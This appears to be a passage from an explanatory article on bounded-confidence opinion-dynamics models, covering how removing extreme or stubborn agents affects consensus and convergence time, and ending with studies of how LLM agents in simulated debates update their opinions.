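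The fragile consensus depends on a few agents whose opinions lie between those of the large blocks. Lorenz's simulation at ε = 0.16 shows three large blocks after eight steps, with a small group on either side of the central block. The agents in each small group are influenced by both the central block and one outer block, and they slowly draw the two together. The configuration looks stable for a long time. At slightly narrower spreads, no such connecting groups last, and the outer blocks remain separate.

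This effect seems to need many agents and very evenly spaced starting opinions. Lorenz found the return of consensus with 1,001 evenly spaced agents but not with 101, and expected it to be weaker when opinions are less evenly spread. The effect is probably not a reason to keep the extremists in a committee of ten, but it does show that removing extremists isn't always safe.

Hegselmann (2023) writes in *Bounded Confidence Revisited* that the 2002 paper with Krause suggested smooth changes as ε rises, when the transitions are actually "wild, chaotic and non-monotonic". Adding links between agents can also have non-monotonic effects. In the simulations in *Nonmonotonic consensus transitions*, on sparse networks with ε near 0.2, extra links at first help agents agree but, beyond a certain density, split them up again.

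Uneven removal can do damage even in a small group. Put five agents at 0, one at 0.5 and five at 1, with ε = 0.5. The two camps can't hear each other, but both hear the agent in the middle, who stays at 0.5 because the pulls cancel out. The camps edge towards the middle until they can hear each other, and everyone agrees at step 5. Now remove some of the agents at 0 and leave the others alone:

| Agents left at 0 | Outcome |
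|---|---|
| 5 | consensus at step 5 |
| 4 | consensus at step 5 |
| 3 | consensus at step 4 |
| 2 or 1 | permanent split at step 1 |
| 0 | consensus at step 1 |

With only two agents left at 0, the larger camp pulls the middle agent to 0.6875 in a single step. The two agents move only to 0.167, which leaves them too far from the middle agent to interact with it. Removing one, two or all five of the agents at 0 still leads to consensus, but removing three or four leaves a stranded minority.

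Wedin's thesis gives a rule, taken from earlier work, that covers larger camps. A single newcomer between two camps can unite them only if the gap is at most about ε · (1 + B/A), where A is the size of the larger camp and B is the size of the smaller. For two camps of 100, the limit is about 2ε, so a newcomer can bridge a gap of 1.5ε. If 60 agents leave one of the camps, the limit drops to about 1.4ε and the newcomer can no longer bridge that gap. Excluding extremists mainly on one side can therefore prevent a moderate from reconciling the two camps.

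### When removal makes the process slower

Opinions in a group may stop moving quickly because the group has split into separate clusters. Wedin simulated up to 2,000 agents with random opinions spread over various ranges. The average time until opinions stopped moving grew almost in proportion to the number of agents when the range was 5ε, but hardly grew when it was 7ε. Removing extreme agents from a large group to narrow its range from 7ε to 5ε would therefore make opinions take longer to stop moving. Judging by the thresholds for very large groups, it would also leave the group in one cluster instead of several.

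The network simulations support the same conclusion. At a fixed density of links, convergence time peaks twice as ε rises, first at very small ε and again at the threshold for consensus. The first peak is roughly where evenly spaced agents are just within range of their nearest neighbours and the pulls on each agent cancel. Groups well away from the threshold settle quickly, by splitting if they are below it or agreeing if they are above it. Removing extreme agents from a badly divided group may bring it only as far as the threshold, where agreement is possible but slow.

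Two camps linked by one mediator show how slow that can be. With m agents in each camp, a camp closes 1/(m + 1) of its distance to the middle at each step, because the mediator is one of the m + 1 agents whose opinions its members average. The camps need about 0.69m steps to come close enough to influence each other directly. (Wedin's thesis gives half as many because of an arithmetic error.) Two camps of 100 need 71 steps to agree and two camps of 10 need 9, so removing extreme agents equally from both sides saves a lot of time, but removing the mediator makes agreement impossible.

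### Bounds on convergence time

Two teams independently proved that the Hegselmann-Krause process, with n agents and opinions on a line, takes at most on the order of n³ steps to converge. *On Convergence Rate of Scalar Hegselmann-Krause Dynamics* (Mohajer and Touri, 2012) gives a bound of 3n³ + n steps. *On the Convergence of the Hegselmann-Krause System* (Bhattacharyya, Braverman and colleagues, 2012) has a short proof that tracks the outermost agent still moving. Within any two steps, this agent merges with others, stops for good, or moves inwards by at least ε/(2n²). Mergers and stops can happen only a limited number of times. A connected group is never wider than nε, so the inward moves can happen at most about 2n³ times.

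The bound is very loose for small groups. For six agents it allows 654 steps, while the example above took five. But the proof shows that a group can be slow to converge when an extreme agent has many others near its own opinion and hardly anyone closer to the middle to listen to.

*A quadratic lower bound for the convergence rate* (Wedin and Hegarty, 2014) constructs a starting profile of this kind and proves that it takes on the order of n² steps to converge. The profile is shaped like a dumbbell. The bar is a chain of n + 1 agents spaced ε apart, and at a distance of ε/n beyond each end sits a cluster of n agents with the same opinion. The only chain agent within ε of a cluster is the one at that end. Each agent in the cluster therefore averages n + 1 opinions, of which only the chain agent's differs, and only by ε/n, so the cluster moves by roughly ε/n² per step.

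The cluster takes on the order of n² steps to come within reach of the second agent in the chain. It then pulls that agent outwards so strongly that the chain breaks, much as the end agents broke the link across the middle in the six-agent example. The dumbbell therefore converges slowly and never reaches consensus.

Removing the extreme agents, here the two end clusters, greatly shortens the time but doesn't change the disagreement. With the clusters in place, simulations led Wedin and Hegarty to expect about n²/4 steps, or 2,500 for n = 100. Without them, a chain of 101 agents remains. In *The Hegselmann-Krause dynamics for equally spaced agents*, Hegarty and Wedin (2014) proved that every five steps, three agents break off from each end of such a chain and form their own cluster, until fewer than six are left in the middle. This takes about 5n/6 steps for n agents, so about 84 here, and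 leaves 33 separate clusters.

Time to consensus therefore has to be measured separately. Kurz (2014), in *How long does it take to consensus in the Hegselmann-Krause model?*, counts the steps until a group either agrees or splits in a way that makes agreement impossible. The longest possible times for one to six agents are 0, 1, 2, 5, 7 and 9 steps. The six-agent example took 4 steps by this measure. The dumbbell disproves Kurz's conjecture that the maximum grows only in proportion to the number of agents, n, because its chain stays connected for on the order of n² steps before it breaks.

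If opinions cover two issues, a group can take that long and still agree. Bhattacharyya and colleagues place n agents at the corners of a regular polygon with sides of length ε, so that each hears only its two neighbours. The polygon shrinks evenly towards its centre, which takes at least n²/28 steps, or 358 for 100 agents. No agent is more extreme than the others, so there is no obvious one to remove.

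All of these profiles are hand-built worst cases. Wedin found that when opinions are random, convergence time usually grows very slowly with the number of agents, up to a few thousand agents.

### Adding agents instead of removing them

*Optimal control of the convergence time in the Hegselmann–Krause dynamics* (Kurz, 2014) studies the opposite intervention, in which strategic agents join the group. They can state any opinion at each step, and the ordinary agents treat them like everyone else. One well-placed strategic agent can reduce the convergence time to at most order n^(3/4), from order n for the evenly spaced chain and order n² for the dumbbell. With nine strategic agents for every ordinary one, any group converges within two steps.

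However, the strategic agent in these examples reaches convergence by splitting the group, so there is no consensus. Convergence time alone would not reveal this, and the intervention would look like a success. The agent states an opinion on the outer side of a chosen member of the chain, which draws that member outwards and makes the gap behind it wider than ε. It repeats this at alternate ends until it has cut the chain into small groups, which settle quickly on different opinions. The six-agent group split in the same way, but there the split was not deliberate.

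Kurz notes that one strategic agent can also bring any starting opinions to consensus eventually. In the six-agent example, suppose a strategic agent joins at 0.5 after the group has settled into its two camps. Both camps can hear it, so they move to 0.36 and 0.64, then to 0.395 and 0.605. They are now close enough to hear each other, and at the next step all seven agents agree on 0.5. This takes eight steps in total, against four with removal, but it includes the two agents whom removal would have left out, so it works better here if everyone's agreement matters.

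Differences in open-mindedness can also help a group reach consensus. *Heterogeneous bounds of confidence* (Lorenz, 2008) simulated a Hegselmann-Krause group of 300 agents, half with a confidence bound of 0.11 and half with 0.19. The mixed group reached consensus, but groups in which all 300 agents had the same bound, either 0.11 or 0.19, split. In a Deffuant group of 1,000, mixing bounds of 0.11 and 0.22 also led to consensus, apart from small clusters at the extremes. Uniform groups formed four large clusters at 0.11 and two at 0.22.

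In the Deffuant simulation, the closed-minded agents near the middle are slow to join either outer cluster, so they maintain a small central cluster that open-minded agents would have left. The open-minded agents are influenced by both this cluster and the outer ones, and they gradually draw the closed-minded agents in from both sides.

Excluding the closed-minded half could prevent consensus. The remaining agents would form a uniform group with a bound of 0.22, and Lorenz's uniform group with that bound split in two. Excluding agents with extreme opinions might instead have helped consensus. The two policies target different agents, since the closed-minded agents in these simulations start out at all points of the range.

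A serious drawback of mixed groups is that the consensus can end up almost anywhere. In one of Lorenz's simulations of 50 agents, five open-minded agents brought everyone to agreement near the opposite end of the range from where those five had started. When the starting opinions were the same but a different set of five agents was open-minded, the group never agreed, and the open-minded agents ended up stuck between two camps.

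### When agents meet in random pairs

Under the Deffuant rule, removing the end agents doesn't stop the six-agent example from splitting if agents who influence each other move to their midpoint. The first two neighbours to interact each move 0.1, which widens the gap to the next agent on either side to 0.3, more than ε. This breaks the chain whichever pair interacts first, and whether or not the agents at 0 and 1 are present. For the chain to stay connected, each agent must move at most a fifth of the way towards the other, and even then the outcome can depend on who interacts first.

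In the Hegselmann-Krause model, the four remaining agents reach agreement because the two in the middle average opinions from both sides at once and stay near the centre. When agents meet in pairs, each adjusts to only one side at a time and can move too far from the other side to be influenced by it.

Removal still helps in large Deffuant groups, but only partly. With ε = 0.24 and evenly spread opinions, the group needs a higher ratio of ε to the opinion range, about 0.27, to form a single central cluster. Reaching it means removing about 11 per cent of the agents, half from each end. Tiny fringe clusters would still form among the agents who are now outermost. Unanimity would require eliminating those clusters too, which takes a ratio of 0.5 and would mean removing 52 per cent of the original group.

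Deffuant meetings preserve the average opinion, so removing agents also has a predictable effect on where any consensus falls. Removing only the agent at 1 from the six would move it from 0.5 to 0.4.

Chance makes these effects harder to measure. Lorenz reran the mixed group of 1,000 with the same starting opinions and bounds but different random pairings. This time the group split into two large clusters, which both drifted towards 0, instead of reaching a central consensus. One run with extremists and one without would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of removal, so a fair test needs many runs of each.

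Lost turns can also slow the plain models. If the simulation permanently removes two of six agents, it draws every pair from the remaining four and no turn is lost. If it only suspends the two and still draws them, both members of a pair are active just 40 per cent of the time, so the same number of meetings between active agents takes two and a half times as long.

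## What changes when the extreme agents never change their minds?

Two stubborn agents with different opinions prevent full consensus under bounded confidence, as they do under plain averaging. Suspending them doesn't help, because they come back with the same opinions, nor does filtering, which changes only what the other agents take into account. Removal is the only form of exclusion that can produce consensus, and it has to continue until all the remaining stubborn agents share one opinion. The nearly intolerant agents in Rudas and Török's simulations were close to stubborn, and there too only replacing banned agents ended most of the disputes.

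When all the stubborn agents share one opinion, the group may reach consensus even if no one is removed. Removing only some of them can then slow consensus.

### Agents caught between two stubborn camps

Depending on the update rule, the other agents may still agree among themselves when there are two stubborn camps. For example, a Hegselmann-Krause group with ε = 0.4 could have one stubborn agent at 0.3, three stubborn agents at 0.7 and nine movable agents at 0.6. The pulls on the movable agents cancel, so they stay at 0.6 forever, agreeing with one another but with none of the stubborn agents.

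Consensus becomes possible if the agents at either 0.3 or 0.7 are removed. If the one at 0.3 is removed, the other nine come within 0.001 of 0.7 after 17 steps. If the three at 0.7 are removed instead, the rest agree on 0.3 after 55 steps.

When agents meet in random pairs, the movable agents never settle. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2018) describes one movable agent between two stubborn agents at 0 and 1, with no confidence bound. At each step, the movable agent picks one of the two at random and moves towards it. If it moves half the distance each time, its opinion is equally likely in the long run to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The opinion keeps changing, but its average over time settles at 0.5.

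*Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (2010) proves a similar result for whole networks. When stubborn agents hold different opinions, the ordinary agents never reach consensus, even among themselves. Proskurnikov and Tempo also report lasting fluctuations in Deffuant simulations where the extremists have very narrow confidence bounds. In such a group, removing one camp may be necessary even if the goal is only for the moderates to agree.

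### How fast a group approaches one stubborn opinion

Suppose n movable agents have merged at opinion x, and k stubborn agents hold opinion s, no more than ε away. Under the Hegselmann-Krause rule, each movable agent averages n copies of x and k copies of s:

x(t+1) = [n · x(t) + k · s] / (n + k)

Subtracting both sides from s gives

s − x(t+1) = [n / (n + k)] · [s − x(t)]

Each step therefore multiplies the gap by n/(n + k). The gap never reaches zero, so consensus time has a finite value only if the definition of consensus includes a tolerance. Going from a gap g to a tolerance δ takes

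ln(g/δ) / ln(1 + k/n)

steps, rounded up. With nine movable agents, a gap of 0.4 and a tolerance of 0.001, one stubborn agent needs 57 steps to bring the group to its opinion. Three need 21 steps and nine need 9. When stubborn agents are rare, the time is roughly proportional to the number of movable agents per stubborn one, so a single stubborn agent among 90 movable ones needs 543 steps.

The Deffuant model gives a similar ratio if all agents are within ε of one another and the movable ones go to the midpoint when they meet another agent. With nine movable agents and one stubborn agent, the expected average gap falls from 0.4 to 0.001 in about 540 meetings. With the same nine and three stubborn agents, it takes about 260.

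With more stubborn agents, the group agrees sooner, but always on the stubborn agents' opinion. If the group removes all the stubborn agents, the movable agents already agree with each other and keep the opinion they had. The table shows how each kind of exclusion affects the Hegselmann-Krause group with nine movable agents and one stubborn agent.

| What happens to the stubborn agent | The nine movable agents agree | All ten agree |
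|---|---|---|
| Nothing | from the start | step 57 |
| Removal | from the start | never, but not required |
| Suspension for ten steps | from the start | step 67 |
| Filtering | from the start | never |

If the other agents have already merged, temporarily banning a stubborn agent delays consensus by exactly the length of the ban. Their shared opinion stays the same while the stubborn agent is away, so they resume their approach from the same distance when it returns. If they have not yet merged, the delay could differ, and they might even move too far from the stubborn agent for it to influence them and never agree with it.

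Filtering worked in the earlier three-agent example because agent C kept adjusting its opinion toward the others' while they ignored it. A stubborn agent doesn't adjust, so if the others filter out its opinion, neither side moves toward the other.

### When more stubborn agents win fewer converts

The formula assumes that the movable agents have already merged. If they haven't, a large stubborn group can pull the nearest agents away from the rest, leaving the others permanently out of range. For example, suppose one movable agent starts at 0.4, another at 0.7 and all the stubborn agents at 1, with ε = 0.31. The stubborn agents can influence the agent at 0.4 only through the agent at 0.7, which is within range of both. Consensus here means that every agent is within 0.001 of the stubborn opinion.

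| Stubborn agents at 1 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 5 or more | permanent split at step 1 |
| 4 | consensus at step 7 |
| 3 | consensus at step 9 |
| 2 | consensus at step 11 |
| 1 | consensus at step 18 |
| 0 | the two movable agents agree on 0.55 at step 1 |

Five stubborn agents pull the agent at 0.7 to 0.871 in one step, while the agent at 0.4 moves only to 0.55. The gap between them is then 0.321, which is more than ε, so the agent at 0.55 never moves again.

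Removing these stubborn agents one at a time seems to help at some stages and hurt at others. Going from five to four makes consensus possible, but going from four down to one makes it take more than twice as long. Removing the last one produces immediate agreement, though on a different opinion.

Hegselmann (2014), in *Bounded Confidence, Radical Groups, and Charismatic Leaders*, found the same kind of reversal in larger groups. The simulations combined 50 evenly spaced ordinary agents with 1 to 50 radicals whose opinions stayed fixed at 0.9, and varied ε from 0.01 to 0.5. For some values of ε, adding radicals steadily reduced the number of ordinary agents who ended up at the radical position. For others, a few radicals converted nobody, more radicals converted everyone, and still more converted fewer.

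The same equations describe a charismatic leader, whom Hegselmann models as a single stubborn agent whose opinion the others count m times. The leader has the same effect on them as m radicals. Excluding the leader therefore removes all of that influence at once, whereas excluding radicals one by one can take a group through the slow cases in the table.

In another version, ordinary agents average their confidence bounds as well as their opinions. Radicals have a bound of zero, so contact with them makes others less open-minded. This made a complete takeover by the radicals harder, requiring the ordinary agents to start with a much larger ε. Agents with narrower bounds stop listening to one another, so the radicals can no longer reach distant agents through intermediaries.

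Hegselmann counted final positions and did not measure how long agents took to reach them. Hegselmann also ran each setting only once, always with the same evenly spaced starting opinions, and warns that such regular spacing may hide effects of the uneven spacing in random groups.

In 2015, Hegselmann and Krause extended the idea by treating radical groups, charismatic leaders and the truth as constant signals that pull agents towards a fixed opinion. In Proskurnikov and Tempo's summary of the main theorem, each ordinary agent either converges to the fixed opinion or stops at least ε away from it. The simulations again showed that for some values of ε, a few stubborn agents lead to consensus but a larger number prevent it. Proskurnikov and Tempo describe the general conditions for consensus on the fixed opinion as an open question. These results also concern the final state, not how quickly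 agents reach it.

*Social Influence of Competing Groups and Leaders in Opinion Dynamics* (Glass and Glass, 2020) reports many cases in which the most successful of the competing stubborn groups was intermediate in both size and extremity. Small changes in the model's settings could switch all the ordinary agents from one stubborn group to the other. Removing a few members of one group might therefore change which group wins without speeding up agreement. Stubborn groups also sometimes moderated the opinions of the other agents, so removing them would not always reduce polarization.

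In the simulations in *Characteristics of successful opinion leaders*, consensus was harder to reach when leaders were more stubborn or more extreme, and easier when followers had more confidence in them. This suggests that persuading leaders to compromise a little could be an alternative to excluding them.

### Convergence without a time limit

Groups with stubborn agents eventually settle under the Hegselmann-Krause rule, though not necessarily in consensus. Simulations had long suggested this, and Chazelle and Wang (2016) gave the first proof in *Inertial Hegselmann-Krause Systems*. Their proof covers any number of stubborn agents with any opinions, provided that the other agents all have the same confidence bound.

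In their proof, Chazelle and Wang give each agent an imaginary sum of money, which it must spend whenever it moves and can pass to its neighbours. They show that no agent ever runs out, so the squares of all the agents' moves add up to at most ε²n²/4 over the whole process, where n is the number of agents, including stubborn ones. Large moves must therefore become rare. For opinions on a line, they also show that each agent's set of neighbours eventually stops changing, after which the opinions approach their final values exponentially fast.

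However, the proof gives no limit on how long it takes to reach that point. The budget restricts how much agents can move, but they can spread the movement over a very long time. Without stubborn agents, as the previous section described, the process ends within O(n³) steps. Chazelle and Wang call finding a comparable bound for groups with stubborn agents the main open problem.

A three-agent example shows why such a bound can't depend on the number of agents alone. Let ε = 0.3, with stubborn agents at 0.5 and 0.7999 and a movable agent at 0.3. At first, only the stubborn agent at 0.5 is within the movable agent's range, and the movable agent halves its distance to it at each step. After 11 steps that distance is less than 0.0001, and the movable agent appears to have settled. But it is now within 0.3 of the other stubborn agent, so it jumps to about 0.6 at the next step and ends up near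 0.65. Placing the second stubborn agent even closer to 0.8 can make the delay before the jump arbitrarily long.

A simulation that stopped once no agent moved by more than 0.0001 would end at step 11 and record the wrong final opinion. If the experimenter then removed the agent at 0.7999 and reran the simulation, the removal would seem to have had no effect on the result.

The process can go on forever even if no agent is completely stubborn. *Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Hegselmann-Krause Model for Opinion Dynamics in Finite Dimensions* (Etesami and Başar, 2014) gives an example in which agents have different confidence bounds. On a scale from −1 to 1, the agents at the two ends have a bound of 1/2, and an agent at 1/3 has a bound of 2. The end agents have no one else within their bounds, so they never move. The middle agent averages all three opinions at each step, moving to 1/9, then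 1/27, and so on, approaching 0 without reaching it.

According to Etesami and Başar, the opinions keep approaching their limits without ever reaching them because two of the agents never interact with anyone. They also prove that a group whose agents have different confidence bounds settles in finitely many steps if no agent stays out of contact for longer than some fixed period.

Mild stubbornness can also keep the process from ending in finitely many steps. *Mixed Hegselmann-Krause Dynamics* (2020) shows this for a model in which an agent may move only part of the way to the average of its neighbours. For example, if two agents within ε of each other each move halfway to their average, the gap between them halves at every step but never closes. In experiments with such agents, the consensus time depends on the chosen tolerance, even when no agent is extreme.

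### Extremists who are hard to persuade

The best-known simulations of extremists use agents that are very resistant to influence without being strictly stubborn. Deffuant, Amblard and colleagues (2002), in *How can extremism prevail?*, give each agent an opinion x between −1 and 1 and an uncertainty u. An agent's segment is the stretch of opinions from x − u to x + u. When agent i meets agent j, the effect on j depends on the overlap h between their segments. If h is greater than uᵢ, then

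xⱼ → xⱼ + μ · (h/uᵢ − 1) · (xᵢ − xⱼ)

and j's uncertainty moves towards i's in the same proportion. Otherwise i has no influence on j. Deffuant and colleagues call this the relative agreement model.

The rule makes confident agents more persuasive. Suppose an extremist at 0.9 has an uncertainty of 0.1, a moderate at 0 has an uncertainty of 1.2, and μ is 0.5. The extremist's segment lies inside the moderate's, so their overlap, h, is 0.2. The moderate moves to 0.45, and its uncertainty drops to 0.65. The extremist doesn't move, because the overlap is smaller than the moderate's uncertainty. An extremist with an uncertainty of 0.1 can be persuaded only by agents whose uncertainty is below 0.2.

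Deffuant and colleagues found three outcomes in groups of 200:

- With an uncertainty of 0.4 among the moderates and 20 per cent extremists, only 4 per cent of the moderates became extreme.
- With an uncertainty of 1.2 and 25 per cent extremists, nearly all the moderates became extreme, with 43 per cent going to one end and 56 per cent to the other.
- With an uncertainty of 1.4 and 10 per cent extremists, 98 per cent of the moderates went to the same end, although both ends had started with equal numbers of extremists.

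The one-sided outcome began with the moderates gathering near the centre. As they influenced one another, their uncertainties fell, and they stopped interacting with the extremists at one end. The extremists at the other end could still influence them and gradually pulled the cluster outwards. In another run with the same settings, the cluster stopped interacting with both ends and stayed in the centre. A moderate consensus that looks stable can therefore be temporary if some extremists can still influence it.

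These outcomes don't correspond exactly to consensus. Deffuant and colleagues score each run by squaring the share of moderates who end up at each extreme and adding the two squares. A score near 0 means that few moderates became extreme, but the moderates may still disagree. By the paper's estimate, a population without extremists forms about 2.5 clusters on average when the uncertainty is 0.4. The one-sided run is closer to consensus, since about 187 of the 200 agents end up near the same extreme, which would satisfy a 90 per cent criterion but not unanimity.

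Without any extremists, the moderates in the one-sided case would probably agree near the centre, since their uncertainty is high enough for a single cluster to form. But Deffuant and colleagues compare only final states, so their experiments can't show whether the moderates would agree sooner. It is also unclear how often the one-sided outcome occurs. Later re-implementations of the model reproduced all three outcomes, but one-sided convergence was not the usual result at any setting, and it needed many extremists rather than few.

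Deffuant and colleagues also tested the plain pairwise model with fixed uncertainties. One-sided convergence occurred there too, at uncertainties around 1 (ε = 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1). Above 1.2, the moderates stayed near the centre but kept fluctuating as extremists on both sides pulled at them. The two-sided split was rare and appeared mainly at uncertainties where the group would have formed two clusters even without extremists.

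Marconi and Cecconi (2020), in *Opinion dynamics and consensus formation in the Deffuant model*, use the word "extremist" for agents that start at exactly 0 or 1 but are as willing to move as anyone else. They simulated 500 agents and varied the number of moderates from 50 to 350; the rest were extremists. With a confidence bound of 0.5, the final spread of opinions fell sharply once there were about 200 moderates. One passage ties this threshold to μ, but the confidence bound is the more plausible cause, because evenly spread opinions tend to split in two at 0.25, the other bound they tested.

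The measure is again the final spread, averaged over 50 runs, rather than the time to consensus. The results suggest that a group of 500 can come close to agreement with 300 extremists in it, so it wouldn't need to replace them all with moderates. This depends on how willing the extremists are to change their opinions.

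## Do LLM agents ignore distant opinions, as bounded-confidence models assume?

LLM agents mostly don't ignore distant opinions. Many of the permanent splits in the earlier examples happened because agents more than ε apart could not influence each other. In experiments, distant opinions still change an LLM agent's opinion some of the time, though less often than nearby ones in some language models. LLM agents also sometimes move away from a peer's opinion, or past it, which no bounded-confidence model allows. A group's final opinions often depend more on the language model and the topic than on the agents' initial opinions.

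### Debates about the Ship of Theseus

In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) had 140 agents debate the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. They chose it because there is no scientific answer for the models to converge on. Each agent held one of seven opinions, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), on the statement that the ship is the same or, in other runs, different. All the agents in a run used the same small model, either Mistral-7B or Llama-3-8B.

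The simulation repeatedly picks two agents at random. One, the opponent, argues for its opinion. The other, the discussant, accepts, rejects or ignores the argument and gives a reason. If it accepts, it moves one point towards the opponent. The language model decides whether the discussant accepts, but the experimenters fixed the size of the step, so a discussant persuaded by an opponent six points away moves no further than one persuaded by an opponent with a similar opinion.

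Under bounded confidence, the discussant would accept only opponents whose opinions were within ε of its own, on either side. In a revised version of the paper, Cau and colleagues averaged ten runs and compared acceptance with the signed distance, which is the opponent's opinion minus the discussant's. The acceptance rate tended to rise with this distance and the rejection rate to fall. Discussants were thus more likely to accept a distant opponent who agreed with the statement more than they did than one who agreed with it less, whereas a confidence bound would have made them reject both.

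Whatever their own position, Mistral agents readily accepted opinions that agreed with the statement and resisted those that disagreed. Llama agents accepted almost any opinion. In the first version of the study, even Llama agents that agreed with the statement always accepted the arguments of opponents that strongly disagreed with it.

The tendency to move towards agreement also had a limit. When the statement was that the ship is the same, neutral Mistral agents moved up the scale in about 71 per cent of their discussions and down in 7 per cent, but agents that already strongly agreed moved down in 68 per cent of theirs. Most of the group therefore gathered at "agree", one point below "strongly agree".

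In another set of runs, about half the agents started at 0 and the rest at 6. In the Hegselmann-Krause and Deffuant models, such a group would never change unless ε covered the whole range, but the LLM groups all moved to the agreeing side. In the revised version, however, Llama groups with evenly spread starting opinions mostly ended at "mildly disagree" when the statement was that the ship is different.

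The most striking departure from averaging came when every agent started between 0 and 2, with 101 of the 140 at 0. The Mistral groups still moved towards agreement, an opinion none of their members had held at the start. Rejections probably made this possible. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) use the same framework in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* and explain that an agent that rejects another's argument moves one point away from the other's opinion. A mildly disagreeing agent therefore becomes neutral when it rejects a strongly disagreeing agent's argument. This scoring is debatable, since an agent might find an argument poor without changing its own opinion.

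The first version of the study attributed the convergence to sycophancy, a tendency to agree too readily. In the published version, *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (2025), Cau, Pansanella and colleagues conclude that the agents showed "neither bounded confidence nor indiscriminate agreement". The evidence against bounded confidence is strong for both Mistral and Llama, but the claim that agreement was selective fits Mistral better.

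### How influence changes with distance

Other language models respond less to very distant opinions. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which agents read a post about remote work and then gave their updated stance on a scale from −1 to 1. The experiment tested each combination of 11 sender opinions, 11 recipient opinions and five levels of stubbornness ten times.

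The recipient was most likely to change its opinion when the two agents' opinions were 0.4 to 0.6 apart, and the chance fell as the distance grew. At the largest possible distance, 2, it was 17 per cent for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 24 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 8 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini. On the 0 to 1 scale of bounded-confidence models, the peak is at a distance of 0.2 to 0.3, a typical value for ε. Influence in those models stops abruptly at ε, but the LLM agents' influence on each other declined gradually and never reached zero.

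These figures count changes in either direction, so they include moves away from the sender as well as persuasion. After a post from the opposite side of the scale, recipients moved further towards their own side in 27 per cent of cases with DeepSeek, 40 per cent with GPT-4o-mini and 31 per cent with GPT-4.1-mini. At the largest distance, the recipient is already at the end of the scale, so all the changes there were towards the sender. Persuasion may therefore fall less steeply with distance than the overall rate of change does.

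Small chances also add up over repeated contact. If a recipient at one end has an 8 per cent chance of moving each time it reads a post from the other end, it has a 57 per cent chance of moving at least once in ten posts. With a 24 per cent chance per post, this rises to 94 per cent. The first move brings the recipient closer to the sender, although a later post might push it back. Under bounded confidence, the chance would stay at zero however many posts the recipient read.

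The wording of a message can matter as much as the distance between opinions. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues took a post in favour of remote work and added a sentence that dismissed anyone who disagreed as not paying attention. A bounded-confidence model would treat the two posts as identical because their stance was the same. However, the added sentence reduced the share of disagreeing recipients that moved towards the sender from 53 to 27 per cent, and the average shift from 0.23 to 0.06. An extreme agent might therefore fail to persuade others because of its tone, and could have more influence if it argued politely for the same position.

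Distant opinions can influence LLM agents, but this doesn't guarantee consensus. In one simulation, 20 agents started at −1 and 20 at 1, the two ends of the opinion scale, and the spread of opinions fell. In networks of 100 agents with mixed starting opinions, however, moderate opinions became rarer, and after 200 steps the agents' average distance from neutral was 0.80.

### The weight an agent gives to one peer

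Dhayalkar measured single opinion updates in short scripted chats, without any debate. The script gives the model a claim, such as "Goldfish have a memory span of only three seconds", and asks how confident it is that the claim is true. The script then inserts an answer, say 35 per cent, as though the model had given it. The next message reports that another participant's estimate is 65 per cent and asks for an updated figure. Dhayalkar calculates the new opinion from the probabilities the model assigns to all the two-digit answers.

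The weight that the agent gives to its peer is

λ = (x′ − x) / (peer − x)

where x is the agent's opinion before the message and x′ its opinion afterwards. In this example x is 0.35 and the peer is at 0.65, so the possible answers include:

| New opinion | λ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −0.5 | moves away from the peer |
| 0.35 | 0 | ignores the peer |
| 0.50 | 0.5 | meets the peer halfway |
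| 0.65 | 1 | adopts the peer's opinion |
| 0.80 | 1.5 | moves past the peer |

Bounded-confidence models allow only a few of these values. If an agent averages, its new opinion is

x′ = (1 − w) · x + w · peer

with a weight w between 0 and 1. Subtracting x from both sides and dividing by the gap gives λ = w. Two Hegselmann-Krause agents within ε of each other have λ = 1/2. Two Deffuant agents have λ = μ, which is at most 1/2. Beyond ε, λ is 0 in both models. A λ below 0 would require a negative weight on the peer's opinion, and a λ above 1 would require a negative weight on the agent's own. Changing ε can't produce either, because ε only determines which opinions enter the average.

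Dhayalkar tested eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on 45 claims. A third of the claims were true, a third were popular myths and a third were uncertain. Each claim was tested with every combination of seven starting opinions, seven peer opinions and four wordings of the message, which gave 8,820 exchanges per model. As a control, Dhayalkar also asked each model 315 times to reconsider without mentioning a peer, which brought the total across all eight models to 73,080 measurements. Dhayalkar calculated λ only from pairs of opinions at least 0.30 apart, because the calculation is unreliable when two opinions are close.

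| Model | Moved away from the peer | Left the convex hull | Left it against the model's own drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 21.9% | 68.3% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.6% | 46.9% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.1% | 22.3% | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.5% | 38.1% | 12.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 13.2% | 34.0% | 8.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 24.2% | 38.0% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.3% | 41.4% | 3.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 35.2% | 8.5% |

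The middle column overstates how often social influence moves a model outside the hull, because it also counts departures that would have happened without a peer. Suppose the script makes a model report 65 per cent confidence that water expands when it freezes, and a peer says 35 per cent. The model may then answer 90 per cent because the claim is true, whatever the peer said. The last column excludes such cases by counting only departures in the opposite direction to the model's drift in the control measurements. The count of moves away from the peer is not corrected in this way, so some of the apparent repulsion may also be drift.

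The middle column also includes pairs that start with the same opinion, which are one in seven of all pairs. Their hull is a single point, so any change of opinion takes an agent outside it. These cases matter for consensus because they show that agents who already agree can still change their opinions.

The older models rely on a guarantee that averaging never widens the gap between the highest and lowest opinions. That guarantee fails if agents can move outside the range of opinions they see. If they can land up to δ outside it, the gap can grow by as much as 2δ in one round, when the top agent moves up and the bottom one moves down. In Dhayalkar's groups of 12 agents, the gap grew in 5.9 to 25.6 per cent of rounds, depending on the model. It never grew when Dhayalkar replayed the same meetings with an averaging rule.

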